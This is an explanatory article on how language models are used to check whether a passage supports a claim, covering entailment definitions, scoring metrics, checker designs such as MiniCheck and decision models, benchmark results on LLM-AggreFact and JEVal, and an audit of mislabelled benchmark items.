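# Can language models reliably judge whether a passage supports a claim?

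## What it means for a passage to entail a claim

Judging whether a passage supports a claim is a basic task in natural language processing. A checker is any system that takes a passage and a claim and judges whether the claim follows from the passage. Checkers are now usually language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce words.

Language models also write much of the text that needs checking. A model that summarises a document or answers a question from search results can combine its sources incorrectly or add facts that none of them contain. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small checker of the same name, treats all such cases as one task, comparing each sentence a model has written with the documents that should support it. A single answer may contain dozens of facts, too many for people to check by hand at scale, so developers use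 another model to check them. How well that model does depends first on what "follows from" means, which has two standard definitions.

### Logical and textual entailment

In the stricter, logical sense, a passage entails a claim when no situation makes the passage true and the claim false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains this as the absence of a counterexample, so a single conceivable counterexample is enough to rule out entailment. A passage can make a claim highly probable without entailing it. If all swans observed so far have been white and Smoothy is a swan, it still does not follow that Smoothy is white, because Smoothy may be the first black one.

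Some logical entailments depend only on the form of the sentences, and others depend on what the words mean. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give an example of each. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall", and the entailment still holds if other adjectives replace "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Both entailments pass the no-counterexample test if we hold the meanings of the words fixed.

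Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, is looser. The task is to decide whether a typical reader of a passage would conclude that a claim is most likely true. The computer scientists Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini turned it into a public contest in the mid-2000s, under a European research network called PASCAL. In their overview in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), they explain that they did so because question answering, summarisation, information extraction and the evaluation of machine translation all needed to recognise when one text implies another, but each field built and tested its own methods, and nobody could compare them. For instance, a question-answering system has to recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory supports the claim that Peugeot manufactures cars.

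The organisers set aside formal theories of entailment and relied on human judgement. Annotators labelled short pairs of news text, and the contestants' systems had to reproduce the labels. The final set had 1,367 pairs. Most systems scored between 50% and 60%, where guessing scores 50%.

One pair from that contest shows how logical and textual entailment differ. The passage describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo and six other people. The claim is that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators marked it as entailed. The organisers conceded that, in theory, he could have been badly wounded in the shooting and died of his wounds in 1994. The passage would then be true and the claim false, so the passage does not logically entail the claim. It still textually entails the claim because an ordinary reader would never consider that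 possibility.

A passage can also logically entail a claim without textually entailing it. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) examined a series of candidate definitions in *Defining Textual Entailment* and found counterexamples to most of them. They point out that a set of mathematical axioms logically entails every theorem that anyone could prove from it, including theorems whose proofs are major intellectual achievements. But someone who asks whether such a theorem is true gets no useful answer from a page that lists the axioms.

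In the organisers' later wording, a passage entails a claim if a person with ordinary language skills and background knowledge can infer from it that the claim is "most likely true" (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007, *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*). Under their guidelines, a very probable inference counts even if it is not certain, but a claim fails if any part of it goes beyond the passage.

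Korman and colleagues object to "most likely" as the standard for entailment. Suppose the passage is "John entered a million-ticket raffle" and the claim is "John lost the raffle". The claim is almost certainly true, but the passage doesn't rule out that John won. They propose that a passage entails a claim when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself, not merely that it is probable. The difference is small for most pairs, but the stricter standard is right for fact-checking, because a checker that accepts whatever seems likely would let through many plausible inventions.

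The definition is also relative to a particular group of readers. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" supports "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that the name and the formula refer to the same compound, but for few other readers.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou have a more basic complaint, which they sum up as "entailment by democracy". If the correct label is whatever annotators think follows from the passage, a fallacy that most people commit becomes a correct answer, and a model can score well by copying it. This is tolerable for much everyday text, since readers draw the same inferences as the annotators. It is more worrying for statistics and medicine, where ordinary readers make systematic errors.

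### Three verdicts, often merged into two

The first contest allowed only two answers, entailed or not. That lumps together a claim that conflicts with the passage and a claim on a matter the passage never touches. The third contest tried out a separate label for each in a pilot, and the fourth, in 2008, made the three-way choice its main task, as Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues describe in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. The verdicts are:

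- **Supported:** the claim follows from the passage.
- **Contradicted:** the claim cannot be true if the passage is.
- **Not addressed:** the passage leaves the claim open.

Datasets usually label the relation between a passage and a claim "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" (sometimes "unknown"). In one pair from 2008, the passage attributes a fall in British inflation to lower food prices and the claim is that food prices are rising, which is a contradiction. In another, a tornado kills four people at a boy scout camp and the claim is that it killed four boy scouts. The dead may have been scouts or adults, so the passage neither entails nor contradicts the claim. Systems were less accurate with three labels than with two, averaging about 51% against 58%. The large datasets later used to train and test language models kept the three labels.

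Many fact-checking datasets have since gone back to two labels, merging "contradicted" and "not addressed" into "unsupported". *MiniCheck* does so because contradictions are rare in its benchmark, which pools ten datasets made up mostly of sentences that language models wrote. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) does the same across 14 datasets. Two labels suit someone deciding whether to publish a sentence based on a source, because they mainly need to know whether the source supports it. Whether an unsupportive source contradicts the sentence or doesn't address it is secondary.

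A second argument for merging the two failures is that the line between them is hard to draw. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes the neutral label as a catch-all for logically different cases, from pairs on unrelated topics to pairs where the claim is merely more specific than the passage, and cites evidence that annotators agree on it less than on the other two labels. Even formal definitions do not settle the matter. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) define the verdicts for clinical trials in terms of possible worlds, so that two sentences contradict each other only if no world makes both true. Yet their benchmark labels a pair a contradiction when the passage gives results for patients on a drug, with no comparison group, and the claim is that the treatment was effective. By their definition the pair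 is neutral, because the drug may well have worked even though the results fail to show it.

A two-way checker labels a claim only as supported or unsupported, so it groups claims the passage contradicts with claims it does not address. An editor cannot use that label alone to decide what to do, because a contradicted claim calls for a correction, whereas an unaddressed claim may only need a different source.

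### One passage and five claims

An invented passage makes these distinctions concrete:

> In a six-month trial, 412 adults over 65 took either a new drug or a placebo. Participants on the drug had fewer falls than those on the placebo. Among participants who lived alone, there was no significant difference between drug and placebo.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over six months, participants on the drug had fewer falls than those on the placebo. | Supported | This is the trial's main result. |
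| The drug prevents falls. | Unsupported (overstated) | Fewer falls in one six-month trial is a weaker finding than prevention. |
| The drug reduced falls in every group of participants. | Unsupported (drops the exception) | The trial found no significant difference among people living alone. |
| Participants on the drug fell more often than those on the placebo. | Contradicted | The result was the reverse. |
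| The drug caused no serious side effects. | Not addressed | The passage contains nothing about side effects. |

The overstated claim and the one that drops the exception cause trouble because most of their words match the passage. They are also hard to give a three-way label, although "unsupported" is correct on every reading considered here. If "prevents falls" means that nobody on the drug falls, a reader would probably call it contradicted, because "fewer falls" suggests that some people still fell. If it means that the drug tends to reduce falls, the passage doesn't settle the question, because the trial lasted six months and covered 412 people. "No significant difference" among people living alone means that chance could explain whatever gap there was between drug and placebo, which is weaker than showing that the drug did nothing for them. A strict reader would therefore mark "reduced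 falls in every group" as not addressed, and many others would mark it as contradicted.

The supported claim stays close to what the trial measured. It compares two groups and does not cover what the drug would do for anyone else. Much of the support comes from that comparison. Jullien and colleagues stress that an improvement after treatment does not show that the treatment caused it, unless one can account for what would have happened without the treatment. A placebo group helps account for this. If the passage had only described a drop in falls among people who took the drug, it would have supported much less.

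The last sentence of the passage shows another way textual entailment differs from logic. In standard logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion that already followed, but Korman and colleagues show that adding text can cancel a textual entailment. Without the last sentence, a typical reader might reasonably infer that the main result holds for participants who live alone, but that inference fails once the sentence is included. A checker that stops reading when it finds a matching sentence will therefore sometimes accept a claim that the next sentence undercuts.

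### Supported does not mean true

The verdict "supported" on the first claim is correct even though the trial above never took place, because entailment is a relation between two texts and does not depend on whether either is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusion that follows from its premises may still be false, because the premises may be false. In an example from Korman and colleagues, one may properly infer from "The moon is made of green cheese" that the moon is made of cheese, without believing either statement.

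A supported claim can therefore be false if the passage is wrong. If a real trial had miscounted falls, a perfect checker would still mark a claim that repeated the miscount as supported. Jullien and colleagues make a related point about clinical text, where every statement was recorded by someone who could be mistaken. A claim can also be unsupported even though it is true, as it would be here if the drug did cause no serious side effects.

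Fact-checking requires judging separately whether the source is reliable and whether the claim follows from it, and a checker judges only whether the claim follows.

### Scoring a checker

Scoring a checker requires claims with known labels, which people usually supply and sometimes dispute. When there are two possible verdicts, the most informative numbers are the share of supported claims that the checker accepts (*supported claims kept*) and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (*unsupported claims caught*). These are the true-positive and true-negative rates, with "supported" as the positive label. *Balanced accuracy* is their average.

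Suppose that 80 out of 100 claims are supported and 20 are not. It is realistic for most to be supported, since *MiniCheck* notes that most statements language models generate are correct. One checker accepts every claim, while another reads carefully but is somewhat too strict.

| | Accepts everything | Careful checker |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted (of 80) | 80 | 60 |
| Unsupported claims rejected (of 20) | 0 | 18 |
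| Supported claims kept | 100% | 75% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 78% |

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The first checker gets 80 of 100 right and the second gets 60 + 18 = 78, so the first scores higher even though it accepts every claim without checking. Its accuracy is simply the share of claims in the test set that are supported, so it would score 95% on a set with 95 supported claims in 100. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however many there are of each, so a checker that accepts everything or rejects everything always scores 50%.

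Researchers also report *macro F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "unsupported". Each label's F1 score combines precision, the share of the checker's uses of that label that are correct, and recall, the share of the claims deserving the label that receive it. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high. Seo and colleagues use macro F1 because many benchmarks contain far more claims of one kind than the other.

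Averaging the F1 scores for the two classes is essential because a system that accepts every claim can score well on the supported class alone. In the first PASCAL contest, where half the pairs were entailed, a system that always answered "true" had an F1 of 0.67 on the entailed pairs, and no contestant did significantly better. In the invented example, the checker that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.89 on supported claims and zero on unsupported ones, for a macro F1 of 0.44. The careful checker gets 0.85 and 0.62, for a macro F1 of 0.73.

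Without the underlying counts, little can be inferred about a checker's balanced accuracy from its macro F1, or the reverse. Balanced accuracy depends only on how often the checker is right about supported claims and how often it is right about unsupported ones. If those two rates stay fixed, macro F1 still changes with the base rate, which is the share of unsupported claims among those the checker receives. The chance that any single verdict is right also changes with the base rate.

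## How claim checkers are built and how they score

Four kinds of claim checker are in common use. They differ in what input they need besides the passage and the claim, in the form of their verdict, and in how they learned the task.

| Kind of checker | What goes in | What comes out | How it learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on inference datasets | Passage and claim | A probability for each label | From pairs that people wrote and labelled |
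| General model given a prompt | Passage, claim and written instructions | Text that contains the verdict, often with reasons | No training for this task in particular |
| Small model trained on synthetic claims | Passage and claim | Usually a score for "supported" | From pairs that a larger model wrote |
| Decision model | Passage, claim, a question and the permitted answers | A probability for each permitted answer | From training on many kinds of decision, which makers often keep secret |

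### Classifiers trained on inference datasets

Some claim checkers are classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels and cannot write text. Researchers build them by further training a language model on many labelled pairs of passage and claim. Many of those pairs came from three datasets, and *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) describes how people made these datasets.

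SNLI (2015) contains about 570,000 pairs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw an image caption and wrote one claim for each of the three labels. MultiNLI (2018) followed much the same procedure, but took its passages from nine sources of written and spoken American English. When models began to run out of room to improve on MultiNLI, other researchers built ANLI (2020) to be deliberately hard. Its annotators received a passage and a target label and tried to write a claim that a model would get wrong. If the model failed, other people confirmed the label. The process ran for three rounds, each against stronger models trained on the examples from the round before.

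When people write claims to fit an assigned label, their wording can give the label away. Suppose a caption reads "A man in a red jacket skis down a slope". A worker who needs a contradiction might write "Nobody is skiing", while one who needs a claim that the caption leaves open might invent a motive, such as "The man is training for a race". A classifier can learn that "nobody" tends to appear in contradictions and then ignore the caption. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier given only the claim could often guess the label. *MiniCheck* cites their work as evidence of a known drawback of human-written datasets. A high score on SNLI or MultiNLI is therefore weak evidence that a classifier compares the claim with the passage, as a claim checker must.

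The datasets are still useful for comparing models. Madaan and colleagues tested six base models from 2023 and 2024, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Most did poorly without a worked example in the prompt. One example helped a lot, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The best models then reached 80–90% accuracy on some of the datasets, but none exceeded 70% on the hardest round of ANLI. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch to see whether test examples in the training data had inflated the scores, and found almost no effect.

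It is less clear how much further scores on MultiNLI can rise. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest model's errors on it, and all involved pairs that people could reasonably label in more than one way.

Developers have mostly stopped reporting these scores. Among the major model releases that Madaan and colleagues reviewed, only GPT-3's, in 2020, included one. The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published results on SNLI, MultiNLI or ANLI, so the figures above come from older models, and current models probably do better.

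The bigger weakness of these classifiers for fact-checking is that they transfer badly. *MiniCheck* tested one with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on 1.7 million examples. Its balanced accuracy was only 61% on the ten datasets in the paper's benchmark.

### General models given a prompt

The easiest checker to build is a general model given a prompt that contains the passage, the claim and a question such as "Does the document support the claim?" A program then reads the verdict from the reply. This approach needs no training data. The developer can also add rules to the prompt, such as counting overstated claims as unsupported, and ask for the reason behind each verdict.

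Large language models did better than the older classifiers almost immediately. On the same ten datasets, *MiniCheck* reports 75.3% for GPT-4, 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 69.6% for GPT-3.5. A year and a half later, *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) listed scores on a version with an eleventh dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.2%, and Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 77.6% when it reasoned before answering.

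The drawback is cost. Checking about 13,000 claims with GPT-4 cost $107 in 2024, or 0.8 cents per claim, but even a short text can require many checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, which each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks, which would cost $1.07 to $1.69 per biography at the same price per check. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost over ten times as much as writing it.

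Verdicts can also depend on the wording or arrangement of the prompt. In *When LLMs Annotate*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026) gave six models textual-entailment problems in Farsi, using eight variations of the prompt. The order of the passage and the claim, in particular, significantly affected how stable the verdicts were. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were steadier and more accurate than the models with downloadable weights. All six had the most trouble with the neutral label, although Panahi and colleagues trace much of the instability to pairs whose official label is ambiguous or wrong.

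The effect may well be smaller for a current model working in English, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o are no longer leading models and models see far less Farsi than English in training. But swapping the order doesn't change the correct verdict, so a model whose verdict flips must be wrong in at least one of the two arrangements. A score therefore applies only to a model with the prompt it was tested with, and a developer who rewrites the prompt has to measure again.

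### Small models trained on synthetic claims

The goal of *MiniCheck* was to match GPT-4 with a model small enough to run cheaply. Training data was the obstacle, because the examples in SNLI and its successors don't resemble the claims that language models write, and labelling real errors by hand is slow. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to generate training examples in two ways.

The first method starts with a claim written by a person, such as the invented example "The bridge opened in 1932, and its designer was born in Norway."

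1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. Here there are two, the opening date and the designer's birthplace.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that establish it only in combination. The date might become "Work on the bridge began in 1928" and "The bridge opened four years after work began". The birthplace might become "Ingrid Dahl designed the bridge" and "Dahl was born in Norway".
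3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all four sentences in its own words, under orders not to state any conclusion drawn from them. The document and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence missing, say the one about 1928. The opening date should now have no support. As a safeguard, GPT-4 checks whether the date still follows from the other sentence in its pair and the remaining facts. If it doesn't, the new document and the claim form an unsupported example.
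5. The procedure combines the facts into every possible smaller claim, which for two facts means the date alone, the birthplace alone and both together. The full document supports all three. The document without the 1928 sentence supports only the claim about the birthplace.

The fifth step multiplies the data, since a claim with *n* facts yields 2ⁿ − 1 versions. It also discourages the shortcut that compromised SNLI. The same claim appears with some documents that support it and others that don't, so a model can't reliably predict the label from the claim's wording alone. It has to check whether the document supports every fact in the claim.

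Documents made this way are rather artificial, so the second method starts from documents written by people. It cuts each document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. These summaries are assumed to be accurate, because models rarely make mistakes on such short texts. The method then deletes one sentence at a time from each chunk and tests which facts in the summary still follow from the rest. Finally, it pairs each summary with the other chunks of the same document. These pairs make harder examples, because a document often repeats its main points in other words.

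The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. *MiniCheck* added 21,000 from ANLI, chosen because models had misjudged them when annotators wrote them, and merged the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into "unsupported". The best resulting checker is a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters. It gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and accepts the claim if the score is above 0.5. When there are several documents, it accepts the claim if at least one supports it.

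This checker scored 74.7%, against GPT-4's 75.3%. Running it on the test claims cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Another result in *MiniCheck* suggests that the synthetic training data raised the checker's score. The same Flan-T5 model scored only 61.4% when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples and none of the synthetic ones. In a separate test, adding 14,000 synthetic examples raised the score of an existing checker, AlignScore, from 70.4% to 72.7%, even though it had already been trained on 4.7 million examples of other kinds.

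GPT-4 supplies many of the labels, so the small model can learn GPT-4's mistakes. It also gives no reason for its verdict.

Bergeron and colleagues built HalluGuard, a 4-billion-parameter checker that gives reasons for its answers and can generate reasoning before it answers. A larger model wrote 86,000 claims for its training, of which half were supported, a quarter were contradicted and a quarter were not addressed. The researchers then trained HalluGuard to prefer the answers and justifications of Qwen3-32B to those of a tiny model from the same family. It scored 75.7%, up from 73.8% for the model it started from and about two points below Qwen3-32B.

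### Decision models

A decision model is a language model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers in one pass, without writing any text. Older classifiers also work this way, but with a decision model the user writes the question and the permitted answers with each request, so the same model can check claims, route customer emails or sort documents without retraining.

The best-known decision model is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in mid-September 2026. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) prints a complete request to Jev. The evidence is that a ledger records a delivery of 11 crates, and the claim is that the delivery took place. The request also includes an instruction to use only the evidence and one-line definitions of the three permitted verdicts ("supported", "contradicted" and "unknown"). Jev returned a probability of 1 for "supported" and 0 for the other two.

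Jev also returns a confidence score but no explanation. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for the score. If there are K permitted answers and the likeliest has probability p, then

confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The confidence score is 0 when all the verdicts are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.7 with three possible verdicts but 0.6 with two, so a developer who moves from three verdicts to two has to reset any cut-off.

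TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev is two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than existing language models on suitable tasks. He also writes that it "*can't* hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that Jev cannot write invented text. It can still return "supported" for a claim that the passage contradicts.

According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, says Jev is not a large language model, and reports no results of its own on public benchmarks. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. When researchers ran the same questions twice, 4 of Jev's 510 labels changed.

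Rivals followed within weeks, and some are more open. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched Clef and a faster version on 1 October (*Introducing Clef*, 2026). Anyone can download the weights, and the model card, *clef*, describes Clef as a further-trained version of the general model Qwen3.8. Bespoke Labs made Nimble, as well as a larger successor to the *MiniCheck* checker. An earlier Nimble, documented in *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, adds a small set of extra weights to Qwen3.5-9B and takes either yes-or-no questions or a list of options. The search company Perplexity offers Decider, and Liquid AI offers d1-ultra.

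Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, explain how to turn a general model into a decision model. A general model scores every token in its vocabulary before writing the next one. Duan and colleagues keep only the scores of the tokens that stand for permitted answers and convert them into probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three verdicts would become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Madaan and colleagues read answers from their base models in much the same way, by comparing how likely each option's letter was.

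Without further training, this gives only the model's judgment before it reasons. Duan and colleagues therefore record the probabilities the model reaches after reasoning through each training question, then train it to give those probabilities immediately. The method needs no human labels or stronger teacher model.

### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

The main public test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced. It began with ten datasets, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth, which is now the largest. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label of supported or unsupported. The test set has 29,320 claims, about 22% of them unsupported. A system's overall score is the average of its balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets.

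The latest standings come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson copied them from the public leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and rechecked them on 15 November. The November figures for the other systems depend on that copy, and Hobbs and Hinson have an interest in how the comparison looks because they founded and part-own the company that sells GauntletScore, a competing checker.

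Decision models reportedly hold the top five places. Nimble-v4-max leads with 79.5%, followed by Clef with 79.0%, Decider v1.2 and Jev with 78.7% each, and d1-ultra with 78.5%.

| Dataset | Test claims | Source of the claims | Range of the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | Answers and summaries based on supplied documents | 87.0–90.5 |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | Answers to questions that experts wrote | 59.0–60.6 |
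| LFQA | 1,911 | Long answers to questions | 87.9–89.2 |
| REVEAL | 1,710 | Steps in models' chains of reasoning | 89.0–91.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | Single facts from models' answers | 77.0–80.8 |
| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | Answers from AI search engines | 75.8–78.6 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 772 | Summaries of meetings | 79.9–83.7 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 726 | Summaries of interviews | 72.4–75.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | News summaries of several sentences | 63.9–67.6 |
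| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | One-sentence news summaries | 75.5–78.6 |
| WiCE | 358 | Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources | 82.7–87.1 |

The order of the top five means little. All eleven datasets count equally, so a few claims in a small one can shift the overall score. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, and getting one more of them right adds about 0.08 points to the average. Six such claims would cover the gap between first and second place. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, but Hobbs and Hinson calculated one for their own system, which combines several models and scored 79.51%. Their 95% interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, which contains the scores of all the top five. The test labels are also public, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

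General models appear to be about as accurate as decision models at checking claims. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson found that an unnamed frontier model with a single prompt scored 79.6%, while two commercial decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8%. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with a frontier model on 495 claims from the benchmark and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, although the frontier model cost 187 times as much. The two models made some different mistakes. They disagreed on 15% of the claims, and Jev was right in 41 of those cases and the frontier model in 34.

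Overall scores have improved slowly. The *MiniCheck* successor from Bespoke Labs led the leaderboard in 2024 with 77.4%, about two points below the present leader. The present leader improves most on RAGTruth, from 84.0% to 90.5%, but does worse on TofuEval-MediaS.

Scores on ExpertQA have barely improved. GPT-4 scored 59.2% in early 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 60.9% is higher than that of any system in the current top five. If models were simply too weak, two years of better models should have raised the scores, so ambiguous or mistaken labels are a more likely explanation for at least part of the shortfall. ExpertQA also lowers every overall score, and without it Nimble-v4-max would average 81.4%.

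### Decision models against general models on JEVal

LLM-AggreFact tests one task. Duan and colleagues built a broader benchmark, JEVal, to find out which kinds of decision suit the new models. It has 11,257 questions from 36 existing datasets in ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and the use of software tools. About a sixth of the questions are in Chinese and the rest are in English. Each question includes some background, an instruction and a fixed set of possible answers. The multiple-choice questions have a median of five options. They took at most 200 questions from each of 58 subtasks to keep large datasets from dominating.

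The table shows the strongest of 25 set-ups and a few of the others for comparison. All 25 were tested on the 10,938 questions that have a single correct answer rather than a rating.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | General, without thinking | 80.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General, with thinking | 80.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | General, without thinking | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General, with thinking | 79.7 |
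| Qwen3.8-27B | General, with thinking | 79.5 |
| SII-Decision-27B | Decision model | 79.2 |
| Jev | Decision model | 78.4 |
| Kev-27B | Decision model | 77.2 |
| Nimble-9B | Decision model | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General, without thinking | 73.8 |

These scores are plain accuracies on questions that mostly have more than two options, so they are not comparable with the balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact, even though the top scores in both cases are near 79%.

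Duan and colleagues made SII-Decision-27B from Qwen3.8-27B using the training method described earlier. It comes within 0.3 points of Qwen3.8-27B's score with thinking, and it answers a typical question in about a tenth of a second. The training seems to give the model most of the benefit of thinking while letting it answer immediately. Four of the smaller decision models, however, scored below 40%.

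Duan and colleagues were testing their own model alongside the others, which is a reason for caution. They also ran both GPT-6 models with reasoning switched off and included no model from Anthropic or Google, so the near-tie is with general models that may not be the best available.

The results by field are the most relevant to claim checking. Decision models did best when the background text contained the evidence. On questions about long documents, SII-Decision-27B and Kev-27B had the highest accuracy of all 25 set-ups. In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six points behind the best general model. Duan and colleagues attribute this gap to specialist knowledge. Thinking does not explain it, because GPT-6-Luna came first or second in all three fields without thinking.

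Comparing a claim with a passage mostly suits decision models, which is consistent with their position on LLM-AggreFact. But recognizing that a passage supports a claim sometimes requires specialist knowledge, as in the ferrous sulfate example. Decision models are weak in specialist fields, so they may judge technical claims less reliably, though JEVal does not measure how much less.

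## Where people disagree about the right answer

When a checker's verdict differs from the human label, benchmarks count it as the checker's mistake. But sometimes the label is wrong, and sometimes careful readers disagree about whether the passage supports the claim. If such cases are common, part of a checker's measured error comes from the labels.

### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Seo and colleagues tried to measure how large that part is. They drew 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks: the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. Checking one claim by hand took about four minutes, so they used models to narrow down which claims to check.

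1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and gave reasons. On about 40% of the claims, at least one verdict differed from the human label.
2. Another model, given three different prompts, judged whether the reasons covered the whole claim, led to the stated verdict and were sound at each step. Reasons for 344 claims passed all three tests.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and answered two questions: is the reasoning correct, and is anything about it debatable?

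When both readers found nothing debatable about a claim, the team counted the original label as wrong if both judged the model's reasoning correct, and the model as wrong if both judged it incorrect. All other claims counted as ambiguous. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, so the team rechecked 171 where the disagreement might have been a mistake.

| Outcome | Claims | Share of those inspected | Share of all 1,749 |
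|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Seo and colleagues then corrected the 117 wrong labels and moved the ambiguous claims into a separate set called GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 claims form the cleaned set, ClearFacts. The table gives macro F1 for nine checkers. MiniCheck 7B is a specialised checker, and the others are general models prompted without worked examples.

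| Checker | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | Rank before and after | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1, 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2, 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3, 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4, 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5, 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6, 6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | 7, 7 | 10.6 |
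| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8, 8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9, 9 | 13.5 |

Before the labels were cleaned, o1 scored 27.3 points below perfect. Cleaning them reduced that gap to 14.6 points, so nearly half of o1's apparent error came from wrong or disputable labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest checker, such labels accounted for only a fifth of the apparent error. Bad labels limit every checker's score, and they account for a larger share of the remaining error as checkers improve. They probably matter more for the models of 2026 than for the ones tested here.

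The method makes the models look somewhat better than they are. People inspected a claim only if a model's verdict differed from its label, so every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict. Wrong labels that matched all four models' verdicts went uncorrected. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other general models probably share many of their tendencies. MiniCheck 7B may have dropped from second to fifth partly because it shares fewer of them.

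The same selection explains much of the very low scores on GrayFacts. It contains only claims where a model had rejected the original label, so similar models were bound to do badly. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the benchmarks treat unclear cases differently, which may also be true. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts, which is better evidence than the low scores that GrayFacts claims are hard to judge.

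In GrayFacts, the models usually disagreed with the original annotators by accepting claims that the annotators thought went slightly too far. o1 accepted over 80% of the claims in each of the four main kinds of ambiguity but contradicted the original label about nine times in ten, so most of those labels must have been "unsupported".

### What the audit leaves out

The 68 model errors undercount the models' mistakes because they include only those whose reasoning was good enough to get past another model. Roughly 350 other claims had disputed labels, but nobody inspected them because the reasons failed the tests. Many of those disputes were presumably model mistakes. o1's score on ClearFacts implies roughly 230 wrong verdicts on the 1,590 claims. Nearly half of the 68 errors missed a detail of the claim. In one case, the claim called a man his father's youngest son, and the model confirmed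 only that he was a son.

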